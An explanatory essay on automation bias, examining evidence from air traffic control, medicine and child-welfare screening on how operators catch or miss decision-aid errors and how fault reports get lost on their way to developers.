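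An average effect near zero can result from a gain on the conflicts that the aid flags and a loss on those it misses. Suppose controllers find 80 per cent of conflicts by hand. With an aid, they find 95 per cent of the conflicts it flags but only 40 per cent of those it misses. If the aid flags 90 per cent of all conflicts, they find 89.5 per cent in total, a clear improvement. But they find only half as many of the conflicts the aid misses as they would by hand, and they are the only safeguard for those. If the aid flags fewer than about 73 per cent, controllers find fewer conflicts overall than they would without it.

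Rein and colleagues estimated this break-even point from 34 comparisons in 12 published studies, relating each aid's accuracy to the difference it made to people's performance. On average, an aid had to be right about 65 per cent of the time before people did better with it than without it (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 72 per cent).

The break-even point is a weak basis for a design standard, as the authors made clear. Only two of the studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from the same research group. Without those two studies, the authors could not have calculated a break-even point. Many of the participants were students, and the tasks ranged from baggage screening to flying drones. Only Rovira and Parasuraman's study used certified controllers.

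Another problem is that the meaning of "right 65 per cent of the time" for a conflict probe depends on which cases are counted. Consider 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. The probe flags 9 of the 10 and also raises false alerts for 20 harmless pairs. It classifies 979 pairs correctly, so it is 97.9 per cent accurate. But only 9 of its 29 alerts, or 31 per cent, are valid, and the alerts are what the controller sees. Excluding the 970 harmless pairs for which the probe correctly gave no alert reduces its accuracy to 30 per cent.

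Rein and colleagues found the same thing with the FAA's real conflict probe, using test data built from recorded traffic. The probe's accuracy was above the whole confidence interval for the break-even point when they credited it for every harmless pair it did not flag, and below the interval when they credited it for none. They concluded that a correct silence should count only if it gives the controller useful information, which excludes silences about aircraft that nobody would have worried about.

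In one set of these tests, the probe almost never missed a conflict completely, so the analysts counted late alerts as misses instead. Because complete misses were so rare, a controller could work for a long time without seeing one.

When automation stops altogether, people at least have a chance of noticing, but taking over is still difficult. General Aviation News (2009) reported an experiment in which the researcher Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had been using more of it detected fewer collisions. She explained that heavy automation leaves the controller out of the decision-making.

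### False alerts in real traffic

Since false alerts are less harmful than misses in these experiments, designers have some reason to make a tool more sensitive. The usual objection is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who receive many false alerts start to ignore the true ones or react late.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested whether frequent false alerts lead controllers in real control rooms to ignore true ones or respond to them late. The study used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities to establish whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its trajectory in response, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost separation. False alerts made up 47 per cent of the total. Facilities with a higher share of them did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true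 alerts, nor more losses of separation. The paper concluded that this cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent.

The controllers had often acted before the alert appeared, which is reassuring about their skill. They were watching the radar themselves and had already found the conflict, so the tool was a check on their work rather than the reverse. The result therefore doesn't show that they would have noticed bad advice from the tool. It also concerns alerts that did appear, so it provides little evidence about conflicts the tool didn't flag. And with only five facilities to compare, a modest cry-wolf effect could have gone undetected.

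Controllers who don't respond to an alert have not necessarily failed either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* used automation data from en route, approach and tower facilities. Controllers did not respond to most of the alerts, and many of these were very brief. In detection terms, ignoring a false alert is a correct decision, but a measure that counts only responses would score it as a failure.

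The share of false alerts can also be much higher than in Wickens and colleagues' data. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of short-term conflict alerts in a West African system for upper airspace. Experts classified 313 of the 315 alerts as false (99.4 per cent), so a controller who dismissed every alert unread would have been wrong only twice. There is evidence that people stay attentive when about half the alerts are false, but they may not when nearly all of them are.

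### Whether controllers accept advice on what to do

When a controller gets an alert about a possible problem, she decides what to do about it. A recommendation also includes a proposed solution, so she has to judge a plan that may differ from her own without being wrong.

The European research project MAHALO studied this with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the experiment. The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine work and recommended a heading change for each conflict. Some recommendations imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, some imitated those of the whole group, and others came from a model that optimised the route without regard to anyone's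 preferences. Each controller completed 18 short runs. The researchers could analyse only 32 controllers' results because of faulty data.

The kind of advice controllers agreed with most varied between scenarios. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed significantly more with the personal and group advice than with the optimised advice, while in one Italian scenario they agreed most with the optimised advice. Westin and colleagues suggest this was because the optimised advice was quite different in the two countries. In Italy it came early, proposed a small turn and aimed to keep the aircraft 6 to 8 miles apart, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10 miles. Controllers generally responded better to advice that aimed for a distance close to the one they usually kept between aircraft.

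The personal advice was also less personal than the name suggests. Controllers did not provide enough data to train a model for each of them, so the researchers derived the advice from patterns in their earlier choices. Most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time.

MAHALO measured whether controllers accepted advice, not whether they could catch unsafe advice, but it does show that controllers can override a tool for other reasons. A controller who changes a safe 10-mile solution because she prefers 7 miles has rejected advice that was sound as far as separation is concerned. Her decision may still be sensible if the smaller turn makes the traffic easier to manage, but a safety department would be mistaken to count her override as evidence of an error in the tool.

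Controllers' preference for familiar solutions could also lead them to accept a wrong recommendation. If a recommendation resembles a controller's usual practice but relies on a bad wind forecast, she has no obvious reason to check it more closely. MAHALO did not test this. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its outputs without inspecting them first. They are right to be cautious, but they can still overlook errors when they inspect the outputs.

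### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has more recent evidence than aviation on machine-learning tools, including language models. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how such tools affect doctors' diagnoses. In experiments where people read medical images, including mammograms, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer. Both forms of automation bias therefore seem to occur among trained readers.

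Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians, even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Van Zyl, apparently describing the same trial, says it was randomised and that the automation bias was significant.

Sánchez nevertheless grades this evidence of harm as a "signal", one level below "demonstrated". He uses that label for findings that rest on a single study, simulated reading or trials without the comparison they need. The review is also limited because he selected the studies by himself and did not aim to be exhaustive.

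Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The scores don't show whether the physicians rejected good answers or didn't ask in a way that produced them, but physicians who simply trusted the model too much would have scored closer to 92 per cent.

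The strongest evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in actual breast screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

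MASAI is compatible with the experiments with wrong advice because a good tool can improve overall results while people become worse at catching its errors, as in the invented example of the controllers. Overall results matter most to a hospital deciding whether to use AI. But anyone who relies on radiologists to discover that the tool fails on a certain kind of image needs to know how they perform on those images, which a better overall detection rate does not show.

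Routine use of AI may also weaken the skill operators need to catch a wrong recommendation. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them might explain the drop. If the doctors' skill did decline, they are less able to recognise a wrong output for themselves.

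### What the laboratory does to the figures

Experimenters need wrong advice to occur often, or they would wait a long time for a result. In Rein and colleagues' set of studies, the aids were wrong in 2 to 40 per cent of cases. In breast screening, there are about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, so a random set of 50 women would usually contain no cancer at all, let alone one that the AI had missed. Researchers who want to test readers on missed cancers therefore have to add them to the set.

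People who learn that a tool often fails should become more suspicious of it. In the table of invented figures above, the same operator catches 74 per cent of errors when a third of the advice is wrong, but only 10 per cent when 1 in 100 recommendations is wrong and the costs are equal. Experiments may therefore overstate how often operators catch errors at work.

Other features of experiments make participants look worse than they would be at work. Participants may have used a simulated tool for only an hour, and nobody is hurt if they accept its wrong advice. A radiologist at work can look at earlier scans or ask a colleague, and a controller can ask the pilot. People at work also know they will have to answer for a serious mistake.

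Rein and colleagues included only studies in which participants had experienced the aid's errors in training or at least knew that it was imperfect. Participants also had to be able to see all the raw data the aid used. These conditions make it easier to check the aid's recommendations, but a local traffic manager who receives a SMART reroute may not have seen the tool fail and is unlikely to have all of its data in front of her.

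These effects shift the catch rate in different directions and nobody has measured their combined effect, so a catch rate from an experiment should not be applied to a control room. Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers detected a conflict better by hand than with an imperfect aid, and both conditions were equally artificial.

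### Remedies at the operator's desk

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Many systems show their assessment first and ask the person to confirm or change it. People can then anchor on that assessment and adjust too little from it. Agudo and colleagues tested whether reversing the order helps. In their first experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain judged three fictional criminal cases with support from an invented AI system. Each case came with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw the AI's assessment before judging each case, and the other group judged first.

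In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging. Agudo and colleagues also describe similar results from other researchers. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing an incorrect AI suggestion did better and followed it less, though they were still somewhat biased. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be rearrested, and were most accurate when they gave a judgement both before and after seeing the advice.

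This makes judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation the best-supported remedy, but the evidence comes from simple tasks and, in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, from laypeople. The researchers defend using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike in judicial decisions, but the same may not be true of controllers.

Judging first also takes time. A traffic manager with an hour to plan could write down her preferred route before opening SMART's recommendation, but a controller could not assess every pair of aircraft before looking at the conflict probe, which is meant to spare her that work. The method also does little against omission errors, because when the tool gives no alert, nothing prompts her to form her own view.

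In MAHALO, researchers showed controllers the advice with three levels of explanation. The simplest display contained only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict, and the third also stated in words what distance the solution aimed for. The extra information had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded. Where there was a tendency, they responded less favourably when given more information.

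Westin and colleagues do not consider this a failure. A controller who can see that the tool's target is 10 miles can compare it with her own preference and change the target. They argue that an explanation should help people decide whether the advice suits the situation, and that people should accept it less often when it doesn't. The goal is reasonable, but the experiment measured responses to preferences, not whether controllers detected errors. An explanation can also repeat the tool's mistake. If the tool uses a wrong wind forecast to calculate that the aircraft will pass 7 miles apart, the explanation can report that calculation clearly and accurately, but the distance will still be wrong.

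**Confidence displays.** The FAA's conflict probe has long graded its warnings by colour. Rein and colleagues explain that a red number means the aircraft themselves are predicted to come too close, while a yellow number means that only the margins around their expected positions are. They did not test whether the colours help controllers spot false alerts.

In an experiment described by Agudo and colleagues, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues told participants that a program for predicting reoffending was right 68 per cent of the time. Participants changed their own prediction in only a minority of cases after seeing the program's. But they had made their prediction first, so the effect of knowing the program's accuracy cannot be separated from the effect of that order. An overall accuracy figure also does not show whether the tool is right in a particular case. Displaying the tool's confidence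 for each case would be more useful, provided that the tool is less confident when it is wrong. A trajectory predictor that cannot detect errors in its wind data would not meet this condition, because its confidence would not fall when the data were wrong.

The physicians in the trial that Sánchez reviewed were misled despite their training in AI literacy. It would take a comparison with similar physicians who had no such training to find out whether the training made them less likely to be misled.

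Training could instead have operators practice with a tool that fails, so that they learn what its errors look like, or work regularly without the tool, so that they keep the skill to notice them. The colonoscopy figures are a reason to try regular work without the tool, but the study measured what happened after doctors began using AI routinely and did not test a way of preventing the decline.

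## Why one operator rarely sees a repeated error

An operator who rejects a wrong recommendation has dealt with one case. To discover that the tool keeps making the same mistake, she has to connect that case with others, which even a careful operator may not manage. She sees few cases, and her own actions often hide whether the tool was right. She also gets used to working around its faults, and may share the mistaken assumptions built into it or pick them up by using it.

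### Too few cases

Suppose that 2 per cent of a tool's recommendations are wrong, and that a software update raises this to 4 per cent. A controller who gets 20 recommendations a shift would get an average of two wrong ones in a five-shift week before the update and four after it. But even without the update, she would get four or more in about one week in seven, so one such week is only weak evidence that the tool has become less accurate.

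To be reasonably sure, someone has to check more recommendations. How many depends on the risks she accepts. Say she allows a 5 per cent risk of raising the alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real. If p₀ is the error rate before the update and p₁ the rate after it, the number she needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

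The two constants come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. In this example, the formula gives (0.230 + 0.165) / 0.02 = 19.75, which squared is about 390. Among 390 recommendations, she would expect about 8 wrong ones at the old error rate and 16 at the new one, and she would raise the alarm if she found 13 or more.

One controller needs about 20 shifts to see that many cases, and she has to keep a tally. Forty desks that pool their cases need half a shift. If the operators notice only half of the wrong recommendations, the rate they record rises from 1 to 2 per cent, and the number of cases needed doubles to about 790.

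However, systematic errors usually occur only under certain conditions. Suppose the update affects only eastbound arrivals on one route, which make up 5 per cent of traffic. The error rate for those arrivals rises from 2 to 20 per cent but stays at 2 per cent for all other traffic, so the overall rate rises only to 2.9 per cent.

| What someone counts | Error rate before and after | Recommendations needed | One controller | 40 pooled desks |
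|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, fault everywhere | 2% and 4% | 390 | 20 shifts | Half a shift |
| The same, half the errors noticed | 1% and 2% | 790 | 40 shifts | 1 shift |
| Only the faulty flow | 2% and 20% | 14 from the flow, about 280 overall | 14 shifts | A third of a shift |
| All traffic, fault in one flow | 2% and 2.9% | 1,700 | 85 shifts | 2 shifts |

The formula is unreliable for very small samples, so the figure of 14 comes from exact probabilities. Two or more wrong recommendations out of 14 raise the alarm, which happens 3 per cent of the time at the old error rate and 80 per cent at the new one.

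A repeated error is easier to find with both pooled records and local knowledge of how to divide them. An analyst with the records of all 40 desks needs six times as many recommendations to find the error if she doesn't separate the faulty flow from the rest. A controller who works that route may well suspect the flow, but she gets only one recommendation a shift from it, so her two wrong ones could be more than a week apart.

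The analyst could also search without a tip by dividing the traffic into 20 flows of equal size and testing each one. With 20 tests, the rule of two wrong out of 14 would produce at least one false alarm 47 per cent of the time. A stricter rule of four wrong out of 27 keeps that risk below 5 per cent and requires about 540 recommendations in total, still far fewer than 1,700. This works only because she divided the traffic by flow. If she had divided it by time of day, the faulty cases would probably have been spread across all the groups, and dividing the traffic would have helped little.

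Forty desks working the same half-shift share the same weather, so their cases are not fully independent. Their pooled records might reveal a fault under that afternoon's conditions, but checking whether it recurs would require records from other days.

### The operator's own action hides the outcome

Counting wrong recommendations requires knowing which ones were wrong. The operator often can't know, because acting on the advice changes what happens next.

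Suppose a conflict alert appears, the controller turns one of the two aircraft, and they pass 9 miles apart. The FAA's 2007 study *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* defines a correct alert as one where separation would be lost "if no action is taken", and a false alarm as one where it would not. Because the controller acted, she will never find out whether the aircraft would have come too close without the turn, and so whether the alert was correct.

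| Would the aircraft have lost separation? | What the controller does | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Turns one of them | They pass safely |
| No | Turns one of them | They pass safely |
| Yes | Leaves both alone | They lose separation |
| No | Leaves both alone | They pass safely |

An alert predicts what will happen if the controller does not act. A controller who turns the aircraft sees only what happens after the turn, which is a safe passage whether the alert was right or wrong. The only way to confirm a true alert by direct observation is to ignore it, which no controller should do.

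Acting early also hides the tool's misses. In the FAA study, 67 per cent of controllers' responses to conflicts came before the alert. This is good practice, but if a controller turns an aircraft early and no alert appears, she can't tell whether the tool missed the conflict or her turn removed it before an alert was due.

A controller does get feedback on alerts she leaves alone. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the conflict alerts examined at en route centres and 44 per cent of those at terminal facilities, and none of these cases ended in an operational error, such as a loss of separation. These alerts are not a fair sample, since controllers presumably left them alone because the aircraft looked safe. Judged on them alone, the tool would seem never to be right.

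Medicine has the same problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of TREWS, a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Its alerts made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics, and quicker to do so. If a flagged patient gets antibiotics and recovers, nobody can tell whether the warning was correct or the patient was never in danger.

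Successful treatment can even make an accurate tool look inaccurate. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust it schedule early follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. If the appointments work, fewer of these patients return, and the model appears to overestimate their risk in a simple comparison of predictions with outcomes.

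One remedy is to test the tool only on untreated patients, but Feng and colleagues explain that this is difficult because most of these patients had low predicted risks. They show that the test can still detect a change in the tool under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared untreated. The second allows clinicians to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting distortion stays the same over time.

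Neither condition is safe to assume in a control room. A controller decides whether to act on an alert partly from what she hears on the radio, and if she comes to trust the tool more, she will also act on alerts she used to leave alone. Feng and colleagues used simulations to study how too much trust can delay detecting a failing model. If clinicians treat almost everyone the model flags, hardly any flagged patients are left untreated to test it on.

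An analyst can often estimate the missing outcome later by extending the aircraft's original track past the point of the turn. This is fairly dependable for a conflict alert, which predicts at most two minutes ahead. For a prediction 20 minutes ahead, the analyst also needs the winds the aircraft would have met, or she will repeat the tool's mistake. Either way, somebody at a desk has to do this from the recordings, because by then the controller is dealing with other aircraft.

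### Working around the fault

Some repeated errors are too obvious to miss. Nearly all the conflict alerts in the West African system described earlier were false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* traced the false alerts partly to human factors and partly to a misalignment in how the system combined data from different position sensors. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73 per cent said false alerts increased their workload, and 38 per cent said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic situation. Controllers can experience the effects of such a fault every week without knowing its cause, because the misalignment is in a part of the system they don't operate.

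People who cannot fix a fault usually work around it. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at a US facility had muted the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape, according to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. The FAA then ordered managers to inspect their alert speakers. The tape was evidence that somebody found the alarm intolerable. That information would have been useful to whoever set the alarm's volume and thresholds, but it came to light only through an accident investigation.

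Most workarounds leave no visible trace. In the earlier example, a forecast exaggerates the west wind, so eastbound aircraft arrive later than predicted. An experienced controller may learn to add a minute to every eastbound prediction. Her traffic runs smoothly, so she has no reason to complain and may eventually stop thinking of the minute as a correction. The developers see no overrides from her desk. A new colleague who hasn't learned to add the minute gets the full error, and others may blame his trouble on inexperience.

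Frequent nuisance alerts also discourage people from looking closely. The FAA researchers estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were a nuisance or unnecessary, meaning that they gave the controller no useful information even if the software had worked as designed. The sector-hours they sampled from the Los Angeles en route centre, many of them chosen because alerts were common, had 104 conflict alerts in three hours, or about one every 100 seconds. No controller can investigate each of those while separating traffic. IFATCA warns that controllers who get too many nuisance alerts may suppress an alert before determining whether it is real.

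Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect in real control rooms. But a controller who responds promptly to every true alert may still have stopped wondering why false ones keep appearing on the same route. Neither the Wickens study nor the FAA's measured whether controllers noticed or reported patterns among the alerts.

The FAA researchers proposed a suppression function something like the snooze button on an alarm clock, with a suppressed alert returning if the situation met further criteria. This would stop one dismissal from silencing a later, more serious warning, but someone would still have to count the suppressions to find out that controllers keep suppressing the same alert.

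### Beliefs shared with the tool or learned from it

An operator notices an error when her own judgement differs from the tool's output. If both rest on the same mistaken belief, she sees no difference. The shared mistake can predate the tool's installation. A diagnostic model trained on past decisions will repeat any mistake that doctors have made consistently, and doctors with the same habits will find its output sensible. A second doctor from the same hospital might agree too, because he shares the mistake.

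People can also learn a mistaken belief from the tool, as Vicente and Matute (2023) showed in three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. Some also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. In the first experiment, the label was correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten that were 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. On average, 84 students working unaided misjudged 0.7 of those ten images, while 85 who saw the labels misjudged 2.2.

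The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, tested how people performed after the AI's labels were removed. With the labels, the assisted group misjudged 35 per cent of the problem images, compared with 6 per cent for the unaided group. When both groups then worked without labels, the formerly assisted group still misjudged 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the other group. It also carried the bias over to five new images that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so no correct answer. On average, its members classified 2.9 of the five in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 for the other group.

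In the third experiment, the bias persisted more strongly. People who began with the AI misjudged 37 per cent of the problem images with its help and 33 per cent after losing it, a drop that was not statistically significant. The other group's error rate rose from 7 per cent unaided to 37 per cent once the labels appeared, although the researchers had expected that starting unaided would protect them.

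When asked afterwards, 58 per cent of the assisted group in the second experiment and 81 per cent of participants in the third said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. The question was only whether they had noticed any errors, so a yes doesn't show that they had worked out which images the AI got wrong. Many who suspected errors still followed the advice.

The participants were students and online volunteers who worked briefly on a made-up task, and a radiologist has far more knowledge to help them resist a bad label. Vicente and Matute considered another explanation for the remaining errors, that people need time to start concentrating again after relying on a tool. They pointed out that such errors should fade with practice, and that slow readjustment doesn't explain why the bias spread to new images.

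Participants also made more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, perhaps from fatigue or growing trust. An increase like this could cause the count described earlier to miss a change in the tool's error rate. Suppose 2 per cent of the tool's recommendations are wrong and operators notice half of those errors. After the update, 4 per cent are wrong, but operators rely on the tool more and notice only a quarter. They record an error rate of 1 per cent both times, so pooling their records will not reveal the change. If the tool has influenced 40 controllers in the same way, their agreement with it is no better evidence that it is right than one controller's agreement.

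### Clinicians with a biased model

Health professionals are vulnerable to systematic bias too, at least when judging written cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

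Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. For three of the cases, they received predictions from deliberately biased models, and their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the unaided level. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reported that most of the drop in accuracy came from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often accepted a diagnosis that the patient did not have.

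Half of the participants also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers thought this was obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. With the heatmap, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The improvement of 2.3 points over the biased model alone was not statistically significant, although the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes a moderate benefit.

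Three biased cases are too few for anyone to find the pattern by counting. The heatmap was meant to expose the faulty reasoning in a single case, but for most participants it apparently did not. The output looked plausible because an 80-year-old who can't breathe may well have pneumonia, and a clinician had to know what a sound heatmap looks like to recognise a bad one. The participants were also answering a web survey, so they could not examine the patient or order another test, as they could have on a ward.

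### What the hotline staff could see

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of real decisions, reports a more encouraging result. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help staff at its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses administrative records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some scores were based on incorrect information. The researchers later recalculated the scores and found that most of the ones staff had seen were right or nearly right, but some were badly off.

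Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The tool labelled an investigation mandatory when the predicted risk that a child would have to be removed from home was very high, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the label. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label, but only 57 per cent of those given it by mistake.

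After the tool was introduced, staff investigated more of the very high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Their corrections seem to have been sound. Social workers opened a case or offered services in more than half of the investigated cases from the 11 to 15 group whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent for the others. Staff were less successful when the displayed score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores.

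De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to what the staff could see. They had heard the call, which the score did not take into account. They could also open the administrative records, which still had the correct information about a family's history even when the tool had received a zero. And they had learned to assess cases before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

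The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also had independent evidence, from symptoms and laboratory results, but it was ambiguous, since they were wrong about a quarter of the time without any AI. The fault was also in the model's reasoning rather than its data, so they could not look up a correct version of the same information. Vicente and Matute's participants had clear evidence, but they had to study each image to use it, and relying on the label was easier. They had also practised the task for minutes, while the hotline staff had done theirs as a job. This may be why working unaided first didn't protect them.

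The three studies differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered most. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not vary the conditions. They also left open whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. In air traffic control, the closest equivalent to the hotline call is a pilot's report of the actual wind. A controller who has only the tool's forecast is in a weaker position than the hotline staff.

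Even these staff corrected individual cases without necessarily recognising the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the fault came to light some time after the tool was introduced, and they do not credit the hotline staff with finding it. The screen showed a score but none of the information behind it. The researchers thought staff might have spotted the zeros if the tool had displayed them, but that a neat summary might also have stopped people from opening the original records. A worker who found several earlier reports in a family's file, next to a middling score, had good reason to investigate the family but could not see that the tool had counted those reports as zero.

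## How a suspicion travels from operator to supervisor to safety staff

A controller who suspects that the tool is repeating an error can protect her own traffic, but she can't inspect the tool's inputs or change its code. The people who can do so rely on what she tells them. Her report may go through several departments before it reaches the developer, and any of them may leave out details or fail to pass it on.

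### One complaint, from desk to developer

Suppose a controller notices after a few weeks that eastbound aircraft keep arriving late, as in the earlier example of the wrong wind forecast. When she doubts a prediction, she can see the radar picture and the predicted time, and she may have just heard a pilot mention the wind. An hour later she may remember only that the times seemed wrong. She is also the first person who can keep the suspicion from reaching a supervisor, by working around the error and saying nothing.

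If a controller tells the shift supervisor that the times are off, he won't know which flights she means or which way they were heading unless he asks. He can check with other sectors, disable the function or call the technical staff. He can also decide that the weather was unusual that day and do nothing.

The technical staff check whether the equipment works. In this example, the servers are running and the forecast arrives on time, so the staff can truthfully write "no fault found" and close the case. That entry omits the detail that mattered, and anyone who looks up the complaint later will think somebody has dealt with it.

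The safety department may hear of the problem only if someone files a report or two aircraft come too close. Its staff then have to assign a cause. For years, the FAA attributed most losses of separation to the controller or the pilot, and neither category fits a wrong wind forecast. An analyst who chooses controller error will probably recommend training and has no reason to contact the developer.

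A report that reaches the developer may contain only one sentence and a date, but the developer needs the flight and the time to find the case in the logs. Reports can also arrive too late. The NAS Safety Review Team's *Discussion and Recommendations To Address Risk in the National Airspace System* (2023), an independent review for the FAA, found that the agency was taking up to 60 days to validate events and analyse the safety barriers involved. If a developer kept detailed logs for only 30 days, they could be deleted before anyone asked for them.

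These losses multiply. Suppose controllers notice 20 wrong predictions in a month and mention 5 to their supervisors, who pass on 2. The technical and safety staff forward 1 to the developer, who reads only that a single aircraft arrived a little late, which is nothing unusual. This can happen even if nobody is careless.

### What a supervisor can add

The supervisor is often the first person who can hear the same complaint from several operators. The chance of this depends heavily on whether supervisors share what they hear. Suppose eight controllers work each shift, and each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the fault and mentioning it. The supervisor then has a 6 per cent chance of hearing about it from at least two of them during that shift. Over five shifts with five different supervisors, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one supervisor hears two or more complaints. If the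 supervisors keep a shared list instead, there is a 60 per cent chance that it contains at least two complaints after five shifts.

This calculation treats the complaints as independent. A fault that depends on the weather could produce several complaints in one afternoon, which would make the pattern easier to see. But controllers talk to each other, and three people repeating one colleague's remark can sound like three separate observations. A supervisor can check by asking each controller which flight had the problem and when.

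Many supervisors have little time for such questions. In the United States, the FAA had 1,002 fewer fully certified controllers in August 2023 than in August 2012. The NAS Safety Review Team found that staff shortages led supervisors to work traffic themselves when they should have been overseeing the operation. A supervisor who is separating aircraft in one sector can't compare complaints from the others. A shortage of supervisors also meant that controllers had to stand in for them more often.

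Even with time, a supervisor without access to the model's data can establish that several people have seen the same thing but can't tell whether the cause is the wind forecast, an outdated table of aircraft speeds or a new habit among pilots.

Switching off a function may also force controllers to leave more space between aircraft or do more work by hand. The resulting delays are visible immediately, whereas the harm from a suspected error is uncertain. A supervisor under pressure to keep traffic moving will therefore want stronger evidence to disable a tool than to warn colleagues about it. A warning takes little effort, but it lasts only as long as each shift remembers to pass it on.

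### The missing conflict alert at Zurich

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was handling both planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes how information about a degraded conflict alert did not reach him.

Technicians were changing the sector layout that night and had the radar system running in a fallback mode. This removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screens, though an audible one still worked. A memo from the previous week stated that controllers would have to work in fallback mode, but not that they would lose the visual alert. The controller remembered that the mode required him to keep aircraft at least 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5. He didn't know the visual alert was off,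 and most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed didn't fully know which functions the fallback mode removed.

Several people could have told the controller the consequences of disconnecting the computer. The written instructions were in the briefing room, but controllers had only ten minutes a day to read such material, nobody checked whether they did, and neither controller on the night shift had read them. The departing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms because he thought the system manager was responsible for explaining it. The system manager briefed the controllers but didn't mention the consequences. Management had also assigned a technical expert to liaise between technicians and controllers. He stayed close to the controller's desk, but nobody had explained his role to the controller, who took him for another technician.

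The supervisor's shift ended at about the time the work began. On night shifts, a controller took over some of the supervisor's duties without being trained for them. The second controller went to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was doing the work of two and standing in for the supervisor, so he would have had no separate supervisor to report to if he had begun to doubt his equipment.

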